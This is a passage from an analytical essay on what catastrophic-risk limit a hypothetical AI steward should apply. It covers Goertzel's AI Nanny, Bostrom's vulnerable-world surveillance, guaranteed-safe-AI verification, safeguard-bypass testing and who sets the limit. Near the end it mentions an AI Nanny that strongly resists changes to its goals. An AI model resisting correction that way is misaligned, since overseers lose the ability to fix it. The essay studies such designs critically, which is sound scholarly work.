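Rough estimates are much less useful when a risk is near the limit. If the steward can't distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million, its decision will depend on whether applicants must prove that a technology is safe or objectors must prove that it is dangerous. It will refuse most new technologies under the first rule and approve most of them under the second. Price would place the burden of proof on those who dismiss a catastrophic risk, which is reasonable when experts have described a plausible way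 for it to happen. If Price's rule applied to every imaginable danger, the steward would again refuse everyone.

One way to reduce this problem is to set limits on measurable quantities. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed. About 300 attempts without a success would support the claim that the model meets this limit, at least for the kinds of attack the testers tried. The steward would still need an argument connecting the measured rate to the risk of catastrophe.

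Forecasts with near deadlines can show whether rough estimates deserve any trust. The expert survey implies about two catastrophes by late 2030 if no one takes further precautions, although a single event could count under more than one risk. If there are none, the experts were probably too pessimistic, unless new safeguards prevented the catastrophes. But a good record on 10% risks wouldn't show that the same experts could recognise a 1 in a million risk.

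An AI steward might estimate risks better than people do by rechecking every calculation, comparing thousands of models and studying every recorded accident. This would remove many errors, but Kelvin could not have learned about radioactivity by checking his work more carefully. If a tenth of the risk from faulty arguments comes from faulty theories, perfect calculations and models would reduce that risk only tenfold. A thousand copies of the same AI wouldn't be a thousand independent reviewers, since they would probably share the same blind spots. The steward would also have the same conflict of interest as NASA's managers when judging the risk from its own mistakes.

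The steward's makers could test it against human experts by asking both to predict the results of engineering tests, including the chance of unusual failures. The results would have to be unpublished, because the outcomes of famous accidents such as Castle Bravo would already be in the AI's training data. If the steward made no serious mistakes in 3,000 varied cases, its makers could be fairly confident that its rate of serious mistakes on similar cases was below 1 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in a million, they would need 3 million cases without a serious mistake.

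## What rule an AI steward would follow

A steward that estimated every risk perfectly would still need a rule for deciding which risks to allow. Three detailed proposals describe an AI steward or the powers it would need, but none gives a number for the risk a steward may accept.

### Guardians without a number

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed an "AI Nanny" somewhat cleverer than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would hold back the Singularity, a hypothetical burst of progress driven by far more intelligent machines, until humanity had worked out how to go through it safely. Its built-in goals require it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to prevent the development of technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. It should also avoid anything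 that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it must hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel doesn't specify how likely a threat must be before the AI Nanny blocks a technology. If any chance is enough, the AI will block everything, like the pure minimiser. Goertzel also doesn't rank the AI's goals, which can conflict. For example, a medicine that ended most diseases but carried a 1 in a million existential risk would serve one goal and endanger the rest. The majority clause might settle that case, since most people would presumably object to losing the medicine over so small a risk, but the AI would have to guess what people would think of a decision they hadn't heard about.

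If people learned to build a safe successor after only 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. Goertzel thinks this hardly matters because the AI Nanny would keep everyone alive and comfortable in the meantime. At Bostrom's exchange rate, avoiding a 180-year delay would indeed justify an added risk of only about 1 in 5.6 million. But if the AI Nanny left humanity with a background risk of even 2 in 10,000 a year, the wait would carry a 3.5% risk of catastrophe. Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would prevent the Singularity forever, which would itself be an existential catastrophe if it meant permanent stagnation.

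*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery would have been a black ball. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing illegal things, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, the loss of more than half of world output for over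 a decade, or something equally bad, which is well short of an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's general remedy is highly effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person each year, the total would be less than 1% of world output. Bostrom doesn't say how much risk such a system could acceptably leave. The nearest figure comes from his example of an extreme measure that frightened governments might take, locking up anyone who seems more than 1% likely to try to destroy a city.

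Yet the unspecified level of tolerable risk determines how intrusive the policing must be. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. That would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose 8,000 people each made one attempt, and a single success would end civilisation. To keep the total risk to 1%, the chance of the police missing any given attempt could be no more than about 1 in 800,000, and to keep the total risk to 1 in a million, no more than 1 in 8 billion.

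The design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a steward that could apply a numerical risk limit. A world model predicts the effects of an AI's actions, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to prove that the AI meets the specification, or put an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. An AI that designed DNA, for example, could make a sequence only if the risk of harmful use was below a fixed bound. Dalrymple and colleagues don't say what any such bound should be, but they write that society should ideally choose its risk criteria by "collective deliberation".

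They do say that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the AI isn't under constant pressure to do more. An instruction to minimise existential risk creates that pressure, because the steward can never reach zero and always has something left to forbid. A limit of 1 in a million lets the steward stop once the risk is that low.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if the model has a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a proof of safety justifies a confidence of only (1 − ε)^n. A steward that made one prediction a day for 200 years would take about 73,000 steps. With a 1 in a million chance of error each day, the proof would justify only 93% confidence in safety. To bring the total chance of error down to 1 in a million, the daily chance would have to be about 1 in 73 billion.

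According to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), recent research shows that AI systems can learn world models with measurable error, which would at least give ε a value. But in *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that a system that predicts accurately can still make unsafe decisions because of mistakes in its memory, its planning or the way it carries out a plan.

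### Five rules, three projects

The answers to the question of tolerable risk suggest at least five rules that a steward's makers could write down:

- To minimise total risk, approve a project only if it lowers the probability of existential catastrophe over a fixed period, here a century. (Over all time, any constant hazard makes catastrophe certain, so there would be nothing to minimise.)
- Under a cap, approve a project only if it adds a one-off risk of at most 1 in a million, whatever else it does.
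- Under a 10% budget for humanity's whole future, start with −ln(0.9), or 0.105. Deduct the background risk every year and the risk of each approved project, and approve nothing that adds to total risk once the budget has run out.
- Under Bostrom's price, approve a project only if its net added risk is at most 1 in a billion for each year of delay it avoids.
- To benefit living people, approve a project if they can expect to gain more from it than they lose through the added risk of death.

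Suppose the background risk is 2 in 1,000 a year and the steward receives three applications. Project A adds a one-off risk of 1 in 10 million and brings progress forward by a year. Project B adds a one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 but permanently halves the background risk. Project C adds a one-off risk of 1 in 100,000 and gives everyone now alive ten more years of life.

| Rule | Project A | Project B | Project C |
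|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise total risk | refuse | approve | refuse |
| Cap of 1 in a million | approve | refuse | refuse |
| 10% budget | approve | approve | approve |
| 1 in a billion per year of delay | refuse | approve | refuse |
| Gains to living people | approve | approve | approve |

Only the cap forbids B. The chance of catastrophe over the next century is 18.1% without B and 9.5% with it, including the risk from B itself. B removes as much risk as it added within about five weeks, but the cap does not factor in that reduction. A steward that followed the cap would spare humanity a one-time risk of 1 in 10,000 but leave it with an avoidable risk of 1 in 1,000 every year.

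The makers could instead cap the net change in risk. Applicants would then have a reason to exaggerate how much their projects reduce risk, and the steward would need a good estimate of the background risk. If that risk were only 1 in a million a year, Ord's estimate for natural causes, B would take 200 years to offset its own risk, and a minimiser that looked a century ahead would refuse it.

Project A is well within the cap but a hundred times too dangerous under Bostrom's trade-off between risk and delay. That trade-off assumes the background danger will eventually pass. If the danger stayed at 1 in 500 a year forever, avoiding a year's delay would justify a risk of 1 in 500, and A would pass easily. For people now alive, who have 40 years left on average, A's risk shortens life expectancy by about two minutes. They should accept it if they value a year's head start on progress more than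 those two minutes.

C's risk reduces living people's life expectancy by an average of three and a half hours, while its benefit adds ten years. It still fails badly under Bostrom's valuation of future lives, because it doesn't bring the settlement of space any closer. Ten years for each of 8 billion people add up to 800 million lives of a century each. Weighed against 10^30 future lives, that gain justifies a risk of less than 1 in 10^21. C also fails under the cap because its risk is ten times the limit, and it would still fail if it gave everyone a thousand years.

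The budget easily covers all three projects, which together use as much of it as 20 days of background risk. But the background risk alone exhausts the budget in about 53 years, even if the steward refuses every application. If the steward approves B, the budget lasts about 105 years. After that, the steward must refuse projects like A and C, even though the much larger background risk continues. To stay within 10% forever, it would have to approve B now and then halve the background risk again every 52 years, using projects that carry almost no risk themselves. A steward with this budget should therefore spend most of its effort looking for more projects like B.

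The rules that agree in the table can disagree about other projects. If A's risk were 1 in 10 billion, Bostrom's rule would allow it and the minimiser would refuse it. If a project offered everyone 1,400 years of life at a 15% risk of extinction, the rule based on gains to living people would approve it, but the risk would exceed the budget.

### The steward's own risk

Building a steward is also dangerous. Goertzel imagines someone noticing a fatal flaw soon after the AI Nanny takes charge, when nobody can undo the mistake. One reply is that the AI Nanny only has to be better than the alternatives. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a harmful ideology that captured it might never lose power. Even a surveillance system kept in reserve for emergencies would be "turnkey totalitarianism". *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) uses the term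 "response risk" for the danger that measures against catastrophe do more harm than good.

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe AI Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel disagrees, because the AI Nanny wouldn't have to keep its goals intact while rewriting itself to become vastly more intelligent. That removes one hard problem but leaves the problem of specifying the goals correctly, which Goertzel calls tough and without a perfect solution.

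Suppose there is a 1% chance that the steward fails disastrously or locks in bad values forever. That is 10,000 times the cap of 1 in a million, so a steward that applied the cap to itself would have to forbid its own launch. Its makers could spend years arguing over whether the cap should be 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million while ignoring this much larger risk.

The steward's own risk should therefore be counted along with everyone else's. It uses nearly a tenth of the 10% budget, as much as five years of background risk. If the steward halved the background risk, it would offset its own risk in ten years. To do the same by only screening applications, it would have to block 1,000 projects like C, or 100,000 like A, that people would otherwise have carried out. If governments would have approved B anyway, the steward deserves no credit for B.

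The risk of launching an AI steward may also recur. Goertzel suggests that if nobody has solved the hard problems after 200 years, people could launch the AI Nanny again for another couple of centuries. If each launch carried a 1% risk, ten launches would carry a combined risk of 9.6%, which is almost the entire risk budget.

The makers can partly reduce this risk. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it can operate only when several independent parties agree. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. If a rushed system would carry a 3% risk and a careful one 1%, building the careful one early lowers the total risk by two percentage points, provided that someone would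 otherwise have built the rushed one.

### Who sets the number

The engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, believed that in a democracy technologists should measure risks and society should decide how much to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI developers have taken over both jobs. Governments haven't agreed on a tolerable level of risk from AI, so companies use their own tests and make vague claims, such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability. The paper adds that developers use talk of an arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards.

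Khlaaf and Myers West mainly address military AI and regard existential risk as speculative, so they might well reject most of the arithmetic for a steward. Their point about who should decide still applies to one. But in the nuclear industry, too, technologists proposed limits as well as measuring risk. American regulators use a core-damage limit that matches one proposed by an industry group. Starr recommended that nuclear power should cause at most 1 death a year per 10,000 people, with a design target of 1 per 100 million. In practice, experts often suggest the number and public bodies decide whether to adopt it.

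Cremer and Kemp make a similar complaint about existential risk research, arguing that its usual definitions rest on the values of a small and unrepresentative group who think humanity should develop technology as far as possible and fill the universe with happy lives. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. A steward that adopted this definition would treat a permanent ban on new technology as a disaster, though many of the people it protected might be content with the ban.

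Cremer and Kemp want the public to deliberate about these values, and want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of what would make the future good. They acknowledge that an unpopular view can still be correct, and that researchers have done little to find out what most people want from the far future. Future generations can't take part in this deliberation, although on the impersonal view they have the most to lose.

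Without a public decision, the choice could fall to the few risk-tolerant leaders Growiec and Prettner worry about, who might also feel pressure from competitors. Humanity could then act as if it were far less cautious than the typical person, or even as if it enjoyed risk. The tolerable risk in their model depends so heavily on risk aversion that replacing a cautious decision-maker with a bold one could change the limit more than years of research into the risk itself.

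Competition also lets several people each take the full amount of risk considered tolerable. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson's own figure is 2%. Häggström points out that if companies applied this limit separately to every new model, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after a few dozen releases (35 at exactly 2% each). A steward that counted all these risks against a single limit would prevent this, but it would also impose one Faust parameter on everyone.

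Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would stop all large projects, though under any weaker rule some people would bear a risk they hadn't agreed to. He calls instead for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he thinks neither condition is currently met.

Asking voters for a number would probably work badly, since the public's estimates of extinction risk depend so much on how the question is asked. Voters could more easily judge cases like A, B and C, and specialists could then work out which rule best fits their answers. Approving B but refusing A and C would fit either the minimiser's rule or Bostrom's. Asking the same voters about a project with a much smaller risk would show which of the two they favour.

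The makers would also have to decide who may change the limit later. Goertzel's AI Nanny strongly resists changes to its goals, so a limit written into them could last 200 years and bind several generations who had no say in it. If the steward's authority expired every ten years, each generation could correct a bad limit, but could also relax a good one just when a dangerous project looked most tempting.
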